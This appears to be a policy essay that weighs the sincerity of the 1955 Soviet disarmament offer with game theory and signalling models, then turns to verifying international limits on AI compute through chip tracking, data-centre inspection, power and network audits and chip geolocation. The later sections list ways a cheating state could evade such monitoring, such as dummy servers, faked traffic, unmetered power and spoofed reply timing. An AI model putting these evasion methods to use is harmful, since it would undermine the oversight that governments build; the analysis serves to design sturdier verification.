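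If these figures are right, the Soviet force in 1955 was 1.3 million men larger than the 4.5 million The New Republic had assumed, and Moscow's original offer was to give up considerably more than American readers realised. But no foreign inspector checked the starting figure or the reductions, and the control posts would not have counted soldiers either.

The cuts have good explanations other than disarmament. A large army took workers and money from the economy. Abramova (2011), in *N.S. Khrushchev’s Unfinished Reform*, a study based on Russian archives, treats the cuts as a precondition for reorganising the armed forces. In a December memorandum to the Presidium, Khrushchev (1959) proposed to release another 1 to 1.5 million men even if no other country did the same, arguing that missiles and hydrogen bombs made the large army unnecessary. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's translation,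 he also describes troop cuts as a way to put pressure on the "imperialist countries". In March 1956, he had told the Danish prime minister that Soviet cuts would "shake NATO loose" by making the alliance hard to justify to the public.

The cuts are therefore weak evidence of good will, but better evidence that Moscow meant the ceilings it proposed. Khrushchev already wanted a smaller army for his own reasons, and a treaty would have reduced Western armies too. The cuts do not show that he would have accepted inspection, because he could save money and embarrass NATO without letting foreign officers into Soviet railway stations.

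The withdrawals from foreign territory are easier to explain as tactics. Moscow said that only 30,000 of the 1.2 million men in the second cut would come from East Germany. NATO described the public farewells there as staged and doubted that the troops had gone home. In September 1955 the Soviet Union also offered to return Porkkala, a naval base near Helsinki that it had leased since 1944, and Finland recovered it the following January. Moscow was giving up a foreign base just after asking the United States to close all of its own. But Porkkala had lost much of its military value, and Moscow also hoped that returning it would help Urho Kekkonen, its preferred candidate, win the Finnish presidency and would encourage other countries to send American forces home. Iceland's parliament did ask the United States to leave its base at Keflavik, but the Americans stayed.

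The restraint of Soviet propaganda after May 1955 may also have been tactical. The World Peace Council postponed its May meeting until June, apparently to work out a line that fitted the new proposals. Soviet-backed peace groups then stressed how close the two sides had come and said that agreement now depended only on good will.

Clemens and Griffiths trace this approach to 1922, when Lenin instructed Soviet delegates to divide moderate Western politicians from hostile ones. By August 1957, when Zorin denounced the talks as a Western "double game", Moscow had evidently stopped trying to win over the moderates.

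## Could a Western reply have shown whether the offer was sincere?

In May 1955 Western governments did not know whether Moscow would carry out its offer, and they had not decided whether they wanted an agreement even if it would. A well-chosen reply could have told them something about Moscow's intentions. But that knowledge would have been of little use if they preferred the arms race even to an agreement Moscow would keep, and Evangelista argues that the United States did.

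### Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock

Suppose each government can either limit its arms or keep arming, and ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each would most like to keep arming while the other limits its own arms, but both prefer mutual limits to an arms race. The first number in each cell is the American ranking and the second is the Soviet one.

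| Prisoner's Dilemma | Soviet Union restrains | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government does better by arming, whatever the other side does. If they choose only once, both arm and get a payoff of 2, although both would have got 3 by disarming.

Repetition can solve this problem. A government that plays tit-for-tat begins with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. If the rankings count as points, a rival that starts arming gains one point immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). Arming therefore leaves the rival worse off if it expects more than one further round. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) gives the example of two sides that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects the other to retaliate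 in kind.

In Deadlock, at least one side prefers the arms race to mutual restraint. The next table changes only the American ranking.

| Deadlock | Soviet Union restrains | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States arms | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Tit-for-tat fails here because the threat of Soviet retaliation would not deter the United States from arming. The United States would get a payoff of 3 if both countries armed, but only 2 if both showed restraint.

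Evangelista thinks this second table describes 1955, and he uses the case to criticise both tit-for-tat and a strategy called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). Charles Osgood, the psychologist who developed GRIT, wanted a government to announce a series of small conciliatory steps, invite the other side to respond, and continue for some time even without a response. The steps are meant to reduce mistrust gradually. But if American officials opposed an agreement because they preferred to keep arming, they would have opposed it even if they had come to trust Moscow.

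Evangelista attributes the American preference to domestic politics. Tit-for-tat treats a state as a single player and so leaves out the departments and armed services that have their own reasons to want more weapons or fewer inspectors. Part of his evidence is Defense Secretary Wilson's memorandum of 28 June 1955 against Stassen's plan. American officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982. They released the full text only in July 1989, after Evangelista asked for a review, so earlier writers who blamed mutual suspicion for the failure could not have read it.

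### Did the United States have one preference?

The best evidence against a single American preference comes from a meeting of the National Security Council on 26 January 1956. In May 1955 Stassen had hoped for unanimity among the government's top two hundred policy-makers, according to the State Department. Eight months later, he could not get it from the Council. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records at least four positions:

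- Stassen wanted an inspection force of 30,000 to 40,000 people, with modest cuts in conventional forces during its first year of operation. He preferred no agreement to one with weaker inspection.
- Dulles predicted that Moscow would never accept so large a system. He suggested controlling bombers and missiles instead, perhaps with as few as a thousand inspectors in the Soviet Union. But he also doubted that any real agreement was likely and described disarmament proposals as probably "an operation in public relations".
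- Radford said that the Soviets had no intention of keeping any agreement they could profitably escape.
- Eisenhower said the United States was piling up arms "because we do not know what else to do", and that it had to find something that would work.

Eisenhower's remark does not fit Deadlock, since he did not prefer the arms race. He did, however, tell the same meeting that he could have written the Joint Chiefs' objections himself. A defender of Evangelista's view could reply that Deadlock should be judged by the policy such arguments produced, which for most of 1955 was to make no agreement. This describes the government's behavior fairly, but it makes Deadlock a summary of the outcome and does not explain its cause.

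Radford's position raises a more basic difficulty, because he was describing a belief about Moscow and not necessarily a preference for the arms race. For an official with the rankings in the first table, the arms race yields a certain 2, while an agreement yields 3 if Moscow complies and 1 if it cheats without being caught. He should therefore accept an agreement only if he thinks Moscow is more likely than not to comply. If he puts the chance at 30 per cent, he will vote against every agreement, just like a colleague who prefers to keep arming. Unlike that colleague, he would change his vote if he learned that Moscow was sufficiently trustworthy. The minutes suggest that Washington had officials of both kinds, and some who were probably a mixture.

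The answer also depends on which agreement is in question. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that policymakers have usually pursued several of them at once. The American government of 1955 was close to Deadlock on halving its army but not on control posts, since Eisenhower repeatedly offered to accept them together with Open Skies.

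These preferences could change. In December 1955 the Joint Chiefs called an end to nuclear testing unacceptable. In August 1958 Eisenhower agreed to suspend tests, although the Defense Department still thought this would be a military disadvantage unless the political gains outweighed it. The two powers then stopped testing for almost three years (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). Deadlock is therefore a good explanation of why no general treaty emerged in 1955, but it is weak evidence that Moscow could not have affected American policy.

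### What the offer cost Moscow

An offer is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would have been reluctant to make it. Political scientists call such an offer a costly signal and distinguish two kinds. A government can sink costs by giving something up immediately, as Moscow did when it began disbanding divisions that August. Or it can tie its hands by making a commitment that would be damaging to break.

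Bowen's (2021) dissertation on Soviet signals during the Cold War, *Getting Your Message Across*, treats the May 10 proposal as a signal of the second kind. He argues that Moscow showed good faith by offering to give up its lead in conventional forces and its future nuclear strength. But a proposal binds no one until the other side accepts it, so Moscow would have suffered most of the losses only if the West had said yes.

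| Part of the proposal | Cost to Moscow on 10 May | Cost if the West had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that inspectors could not find secret bombs | Weakened its own campaign for a simple ban | None |
| Ceilings on armies | A dispute with Molotov, hidden from the West | Loss of most of its numerical advantage |
| Control posts | Very little | Foreign officers at ports, junctions and perhaps bomber bases |
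| Access to budget records | Very little | Exposure of secret military spending |
| Nuclear test ban | Very little | Would have made it harder to catch up with American weapons |
| Closure of foreign bases | None | Smaller than the cost to the United States |
| Appeals for trade, delegations and an end to war propaganda | None | Little, since the declaration bound nobody |

Control posts would have been a major concession for a state that hid even ordinary economic information, but the May offer conceded almost nothing because it named no sites. The proposal's clearest immediate concession was its warning about secret bombs. This gave Moscow's opponents a strong argument against the ban on the bomb that Moscow had demanded for years, even if no agreement was ever signed.

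A bluff would still have been risky if Moscow thought the West might accept, because the Soviet Union would then have had to open its railway stations to inspection or back out in public. According to Bowen, Soviet leaders assumed that the Anglo-French plan represented American policy too. Dulles noticed the same misunderstanding, telling the National Security Council on 19 May that Moscow had gone a long way to meet the British and French without realising how far their position was from the American one.

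### Why American officials discounted it

Dulles thought that economic trouble had forced Moscow to make concessions, while Radford thought Moscow was trying to buy time for a military build-up. Soviet leaders probably added to Radford's suspicion that spring by exaggerating the size of their bomber fleet. A week after the offer, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 700 heavy bombers by 1959, an estimate it later reduced sharply.

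Both explanations were possible, but neither man made clear what Moscow could do to prove him wrong. In April 1953 Eisenhower had asked for deeds instead of words, and the Austrian treaty that Moscow signed in May 1955 was one of the deeds he had in mind. Dulles acknowledged in an August memorandum to Radford that the recent Soviet moves "did measurably meet" the Western demand for deeds, but he attributed them to Moscow's own need for new policies. Yet Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, had written in July that the Soviet economy was not weak enough to force concessions.

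Bowen's theory is that governments believe a rival's reassurances when they can see its leaders taking political risks at home. He finds only limited support for it in this case, and more for a simpler explanation, that American officials interpreted the offer to fit what they already thought of the Soviet Union. The two ideas are compatible. Malenkov had fallen that February after rivals attacked his conciliatory line, so concessions could be dangerous for a Soviet leader. But the quarrel with Molotov over the new disarmament position took place in secret, so it could not show the West that the offer was sincere.

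### How much a reply could have taught

A Western reply could have made some of the possible drawbacks real. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Here, a "sincere" government is willing to set up the control posts, and a "bluffer" wants only the credit for proposing them.

In a hypothetical set of 100 Soviet governments, 30 are sincere, and the West proposes a pilot exchange of posts to each. Sincere governments accept 80 per cent of the time and bluffers 20 per cent, because a bluffer does not want foreign officers at its junctions. The proposal is therefore accepted by 24 sincere governments and 14 bluffers, so an acceptance raises the chance of sincerity from 30 to about 63 per cent. A refusal lowers it to about 10 per cent, since only 6 of the 62 governments that refuse are sincere.

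A rise from 30 to 63 per cent would have been enough to change the vote of the official who insisted on better than even odds. But if bluffers also accepted 80 per cent of the time, 24 of the 80 governments that accepted would be sincere. That is still 30 per cent, so the West would have learned nothing from an acceptance.

The same calculation works for other replies. The acceptance rates in the next table are also guesses, and the last row resembles Eisenhower's actual offer.

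| Western reply | Sincere governments that accept | Bluffers that accept | Chance of sincerity after acceptance | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a map of the posts | 90% | 75% | 34% | 15% |
| Propose a few posts as a trial | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Pair posts with flights over a limited zone | 50% | 15% | 59% | 20% |
| Accept the posts without any disarmament | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |
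| Pair posts with flights over both countries | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |

Khrushchev's rejection of Open Skies was weak evidence that the May offer was insincere. Eisenhower told the British at Geneva that the United States had little to lose from mutual flights, because the Russians already knew where its bases were. A Soviet government that intended to admit inspectors to its ports could still have refused an aerial survey of the whole country. Bowen reports that most of the administration nonetheless took the refusal as further proof that the May offer had been a tactic.

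### Asking for a map

The easiest reply would have been to ask Moscow to mark the posts on a map and say who would staff them. The choice of locations would have been more informative than the mere fact of an answer, since a bluffer could also have drawn a map. If Moscow had included the main bomber bases and the stations where trains changed gauge, it would have found the map awkward to withdraw later. Posts at quiet ports, as in North Korea, would have suggested that the offer was worth very little.

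Asking the Soviet Union for a map of the proposed control posts would have carried almost no military risk. It might have encouraged Western publics to expect a treaty, and the Western governments would have had to draw their own map, including sites in West Germany. They did not press for a Soviet map in May mainly because the American delegates were waiting for a new policy and all four governments wanted to hold the summit first.

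Stassen suggested something similar in January 1956. He wanted to send a group to Moscow, perhaps under Generals Walter Bedell Smith and Lucius Clay, to spend some time finding out how Soviet leaders reacted to American ideas. Eisenhower did not approve the plan that day. He asked for a draft speech first, to see how allies and world opinion would respond.

### A trial of a few posts

A trial would have been a much better test. Each side might have admitted a dozen officers to one port, one railway junction and one bomber base for six months, with their own radios and the right to read original shipping papers. Moscow would have had to accept some of the drawbacks of inspection as soon as it let the officers in. It would then have decided every week whether to let them do their work, and each decision would have added some evidence of whether the offer was sincere. The choice of sites would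 have mattered a great deal, because a government that was bluffing could safely have accepted posts at places where nothing of military importance happened.

American officials saw two main dangers. Stassen thought that anything less than a very large inspection system would give a false impression of security. Radford feared that once the United States had made a proposal, its allies would not let it withdraw. He pointed to Korea, where those allies had pressed Washington to observe the armistice strictly while the other side violated it. Stassen's objection is weaker against a trial than against a treaty, because neither side would have disarmed on the basis of three posts. Radford's was more realistic, though a fixed end date would have reduced the danger.

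Western leaders did consider trials in 1955. Over breakfast in Geneva on 20 July, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, agreed to suggest a limited test of inspection among the forces facing each other in Europe. A newspaper report of 30 August, *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*, described the Soviet control posts, an American "alarm system" and Eden's proposal as basically the same idea. But Eisenhower had chosen to present Open Skies at the summit, and his departments spent the autumn arguing about the complete inspection system.

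The United States made its trial proposals on 21 March 1956, more than ten months after the Soviet offer. It suggested testing Open Skies over a strip 300 miles long and 100 miles wide in each country, and exchanging small technical missions to study methods of inspection. The Soviet strip would have covered well under one per cent of the country's territory. Moscow rejected the Open Skies test and did not take up the exchange of missions.

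This is the closest thing to a real result, and it counts somewhat against Moscow, especially its failure to accept the technical missions, which would have revealed very little. But the trial was of the American system, and Moscow had long objected to inspection without disarmament. When Eisenhower asked in January, Stassen confirmed that even a successful trial would bring no cuts for perhaps two years. Six days after the American proposal, Gromyko offered to open barracks and arms factories as part of a treaty that did include cuts.

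### Posts with limited flights

Pairing the posts with flights over a limited zone would have tested what Moscow disliked about aerial inspection. If Soviet leaders objected mainly to a survey of their whole country, they might have accepted flights over a strip of central Europe. This fits McDonnell's general advice that inspection should be intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that one side can use it to collect intelligence.

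A conversation at Geneva gave a small sign that the idea was worth trying. Over lunch, Eisenhower asked Marshal Zhukov whether inspectors could visit large installations such as airfields and missile factories. Zhukov said this was "entirely possible" and agreed in principle. But Eisenhower had not mentioned inspection from the air, and the next day, after he announced Open Skies, Zhukov sided with Khrushchev against it. McDonnell thinks Eisenhower was sincere about the proposal but surprised the Soviet delegation with it partly for a short-term propaganda success. Asking privately about a limited zone would have given up the surprise but might have produced a more useful answer.

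The main risks would have fallen on West Germany, which would have been inside any European zone. Limited flights would also have shown the West much less of the Soviet interior, where many of the bombers were.

Eisenhower proposed combining the posts only with flights over the whole of both countries. He raised the idea briefly in his October *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955) and more definitely in another *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R* (1956), dated 1 March. In the second letter he added that, if the system worked, the United States would help arrange for all future nuclear material to go to peaceful uses. Bulganin called this "a very interesting letter and a very good one", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Arms Control Plan*, but the compliment did not commit him to anything. Moscow itself proposed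 flights over a limited zone in November 1956, after the Soviet invasion of Hungary, when Western governments were least inclined to believe the offer.

### The posts by themselves

Finally, the West could have accepted the posts and left the rest of the plan for later. This would have been the most direct test of whether Moscow wanted the posts for its own security. It would have put Western officers on Soviet soil within months without requiring the West to give up any divisions.

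That advantage also weakened the test, because Moscow had offered the posts as part of a disarmament programme, and even a sincere government could have refused to accept inspection first and disarmament later. A small cut on both sides would have made a refusal harder to excuse. In January 1956 Stassen proposed a suitable one, under which American forces would fall from 2.8 to 2.5 million men during the first year of inspection if the Russians made a similar reduction. But he attached it to the full system of flights, and the Joint Chiefs opposed any cut until inspection had proved effective.

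Washington did not try the posts alone because Eisenhower and his advisers saw them as an addition to Open Skies. In January Eisenhower said the two together could probably remove the danger of a surprise attack. He had less reason to want the posts by themselves, which would have given little warning of the bomber attack Americans feared most.

### What such a test could not have settled

Even a successful trial would not have shown that Moscow meant to carry out the whole programme. Suppose that of the 30 sincere governments in the example, 10 would have carried out everything and 20 would have allowed only the control posts. If both kinds were equally likely to accept the trial, a government that accepted would still be twice as likely to allow only the posts as to carry out everything. The West would have needed further tests, such as a visit to a barracks, before it relied on Moscow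 to reduce its army.

A Western reply might have changed Soviet intentions as well as revealed them, because Soviet leaders may not have decided what they wanted. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the same fear of nuclear war could have led Moscow to want arms control for its own sake or to use disarmament talks merely to improve relations. A serious Western answer might have helped Khrushchev overrule his marshals, or it might have alarmed them enough to stop him. Evangelista's point about domestic coalitions applies to Moscow as well as to Washington.

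The refusals of March 1956 are not a reliable guide to what Moscow would have said in May 1955. By then, the United States had suspended the positions Moscow had accepted, and Soviet leaders had less reason to think that a small concession would lead to a larger agreement. The case for testing the offer earlier is that it would have required little of the West and that some of the people who mattered, above all Eisenhower, were still open to persuasion. He told the Council in January that the United States was negotiating honestly with "a fellow whose good faith we have every reason to doubt".

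## What a limited monitoring offer could look like for AI

A government that wanted to limit the most powerful AI systems today would meet much the same obstacle as the Subcommittee did in 1955. It would want proof that its rivals were complying while protecting its own secrets. The most valuable of these are a model's weights, the numbers in which a trained AI system stores what it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, a risk that does not arise when an inspector looks over a tank. Developers also guard their code and training data, and armies do not want foreigners to know what they use AI for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

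One of the strictest plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban large training runs and move their AI chips into monitored sites.

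A state that rejected this degree of inspection could still accept more limited monitoring. The best options involve compute, because someone has to make, ship, house and power the chips. Foreign observers can count chips or measure the electricity they use without seeing the model that runs on them.

### Where governments and companies stand

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly offered to let the other monitor its chips, data centres or training runs. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on what they now call "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is also covered in an Associated Press story in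 Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is closer to a hot line than to a control post, because each government would decide for itself what to report.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An outsider could hardly check that promise. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they examined.

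Britain wants a wider agreement, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. The third comes nearest to inspection, but experts would check companies, and the statement does not propose that states monitor one another. Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

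On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, offered to collaborate, and objected that the measure was easy to game. Moscow received no reply this specific in May 1955. But enforcing a limit on ability would require more access than enforcing a limit on chips, since testers would have to run the models, including unreleased ones.

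### Counting chips at factories and ports

Almost every advanced AI chip passes through a few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

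Inspectors at the packaging plants could record each chip's serial number as it left, then check it against the records of the data centre that received the chip. They could also estimate a plant's output from its memory deliveries. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and a plant takes in 800,000 stacks, it should ship about 100,000 chips, minus breakages, so a declared output of 80,000 would need explaining.

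Counting chips would show how many each country was acquiring and how fast, but not what anyone did with them, so model weights, code and data would stay secret. Manufacturers would mainly risk exposing their order books.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips from the factory, combined with controls on transfers and on the factories, would be technically sufficient, because nobody can yet build a secret plant for the most advanced chips. They do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The United States also could not make this offer alone, because it would need the consent of Taiwan and South Korea.

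Tracking gets harder once chips leave the plant. Some go directly from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, to the customer. Others pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of shipping documents as low in effectiveness, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind obscure companies. Restricted Nvidia chips continue to reach China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that maps illicit trade.

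Chips that already exist are a further problem. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, with no known owner. Inspectors who started counting now would have the same trouble with these chips that Western governments had with past production of bomb material.

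### Inspectors and sealed cameras at declared data centres

A state could also let foreign inspectors visit listed data centres. Before each visit, the operator would send them a floor plan and the serial numbers of its chips. In the building, the inspectors would check a random sample of chips against those serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but invasive, and would save them for high-risk cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

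Sealed cameras could monitor a data centre between inspectors' visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, already keeps cameras in containers that reveal tampering. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile engine test stands. A camera aimed at a data centre's doors and racks would show whether anyone was bringing in or removing equipment, without recording anything about the model.

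Both methods can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing servers with dummies that had copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run and confirm the identity of everyone who meets them. For video, they worry about live deepfakes and suggest encrypting the streams and placing each camera in view of another.

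Even at an honest host's data centre, a visitor could confirm only that 50,000 chips were present and working, not whether they were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### Measuring power and network traffic

Instruments could reduce that uncertainty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Another uses security features inside the chips. The other two use external devices, one to record data passing between chips and one to measure physical quantities such as power use. A reluctant state might find these devices easiest to offer, because it could keep its staff away from foreigners and would not have to replace its chips.

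Power measurement would work as a kind of audit. The operator would declare which jobs the site had run, and a secure computer that both sides trusted would rerun small random parts of them to check that they were real. Inspectors would then compare the computation those jobs needed with the electricity the site had used.

A site might draw 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while its operator can account for only 8 megawatts. The other 2 megawatts could run about 2,000 chips, which would perform about 2×10²⁴ operations in a month at 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second each. That is about twice the largest training run MIRI's draft would allow.

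Large sites make the method less reliable. Electricity meters are accurate, but it is hard to predict how much computation a given job should get from a megawatt, and Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems. At a site of 1,000 megawatts, an error of 5 per cent would correspond to 50,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. An imprecise audit of one huge data centre could therefore miss more chips than a small secret site would hold.

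*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a jointly trusted device that sits on the line between a data centre and the outside world and records network traffic for later checking. The device can store a fingerprint of the traffic instead of handing over the contents. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the data that would change if the data were altered. The operator can later use it to prove that the data shown to a checking system are the originals.

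A site that serves customers sends and receives data all day. If an operator declared such a site but it ran at full power for two months with almost no outside traffic, inspectors would have good reason to ask what it was doing. The operator might avoid the question by faking traffic, carrying data in on disks or running some racks from an unmetered generator, so the instruments work best together with cameras and visits.

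This package could reveal the most of the four about how a state uses its chips, but it is also the least ready. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round both the outside devices and the security features in chips until research makes substantial progress. The gateway recorder is still only a schematic design. A government could honestly offer tests of such equipment in 2026, but not a working system.

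### Checking where chips are

An advanced AI chip contains a secret key that it can use to prove its identity. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

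The check shows only that a particular chip is roughly where it was declared to be, not what it is being used for. This limit appeals to those who want to protect secrets, but critics see it as a weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for a firm with ties to China.

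Avellar and Grunewald compared this method with the alternatives. The table gives their ratings.

| Way of locating chips | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Inspectors on site | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only |
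| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to hand in a chip | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing the chip's replies | New | High | Not invasive |

The simplest of the new ideas is to request registered chips at random by serial number. The owner would have a day or two to deliver each chip to a nearby embassy. If 1 per cent of the registered chips had gone missing, 300 requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. But the requests would not detect chips that nobody had registered.

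*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours checking a chip's location by timing its replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It considers timing more robust than mailed-in chips or video, but warns that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. The chip has to be switched on and connected, so the check misses anything that happens during shipping or storage. An owner can slow the replies to obscure the chip's position, or use a fast private line to make it seem nearer than it is. Someone who gains control of the servers can falsify the measurements altogether.

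The technology is closer to use than the power and traffic audits. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some means of verifying the location of exported chips. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to his account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

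In November, negotiators were deciding whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out that any inspections under the bill need only be "periodic". That is a fair complaint, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

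All this work serves American export controls, which concern chips abroad. A mutual offer would also have to cover chips inside the United States. China would have little reason to trust messages between American chips and American servers, so each side would probably need its own servers and a way to inspect the software.

### What hidden chips could do

All four packages leave some chips unseen. How many depends partly on satellites, which can observe a country without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually pick out a data centre of 10,000 H100s, because it needs far more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. The chillers for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner tries to hide the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. These figures come from a single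 open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The length of a secret training run is the total number of operations divided by the number its chips perform each second. In practice an H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform 4×10¹⁸. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, and would take 100,000 chips about 29 days.

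The table assumes that a newer, faster chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's Blackwell generation should manage. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use to train a model, so the table uses a run of 10²⁷ operations to represent a leading model of 2026. The smallest run, 10²⁴ operations, is the strict limit in MIRI's draft.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations on H100s | 10²⁶ on H100s | 10²⁶ on newer chips | 10²⁷ on newer chips |
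|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 116 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days | 116 days |

The result depends heavily on how strict the agreement is. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips of the newer kind would need three years to reach the limit, and the model would probably be out of date by then. If the limit were 10²⁴, the same chips could exceed it in just over a day. Stassen used the same reasoning about hidden bombs to argue for a freeze.

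Faster chips also make satellites less useful, because satellites can detect a site's cooling equipment but not how many operations its chips perform. If a newer chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100 on 1.5 times the power, a 10-megawatt site can finish the 10²⁶-operation run in 174 days instead of 290.

Better algorithms shrink the margin further by getting the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by two thirds every year. The hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then match today's 10²⁶ model in 96 days after one year, in 32 days after two and in 11 days after three. To keep that model out of reach, the parties would have to cut their limit from 10²⁶ to about 4×10²⁴ over the three years. By then a site one tenth the size, which satellites would probably miss, could train a model that good in under four months.

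A cheating party would also need to know the better algorithms, and those who discover them may keep them secret. But a hidden site might only need to run a finished model, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out takes relatively few chips. If the parties wanted to restrict the use of AI as well as its training, inspectors would have to cover nearly every relevant group of chips.

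### Would partial monitoring help or mislead?

Those who would accept a partial offer argue that inspectors learn by inspecting. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, and for teams that try to defeat the equipment before anyone relies on it. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test tools that a later AI agreement could use. Verification can also change what governments think they can agree on. Harack and colleagues cite the new ways of verifying missiles that helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let the two countries slow down without having to trust each other.

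A partial system can also make cheating harder. Anyone building a secret data centre would have to find chips outside the monitored supply, connect them to power and keep the staff quiet. MIRI's researchers argue that a coalition could enforce a halt without every country joining, if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

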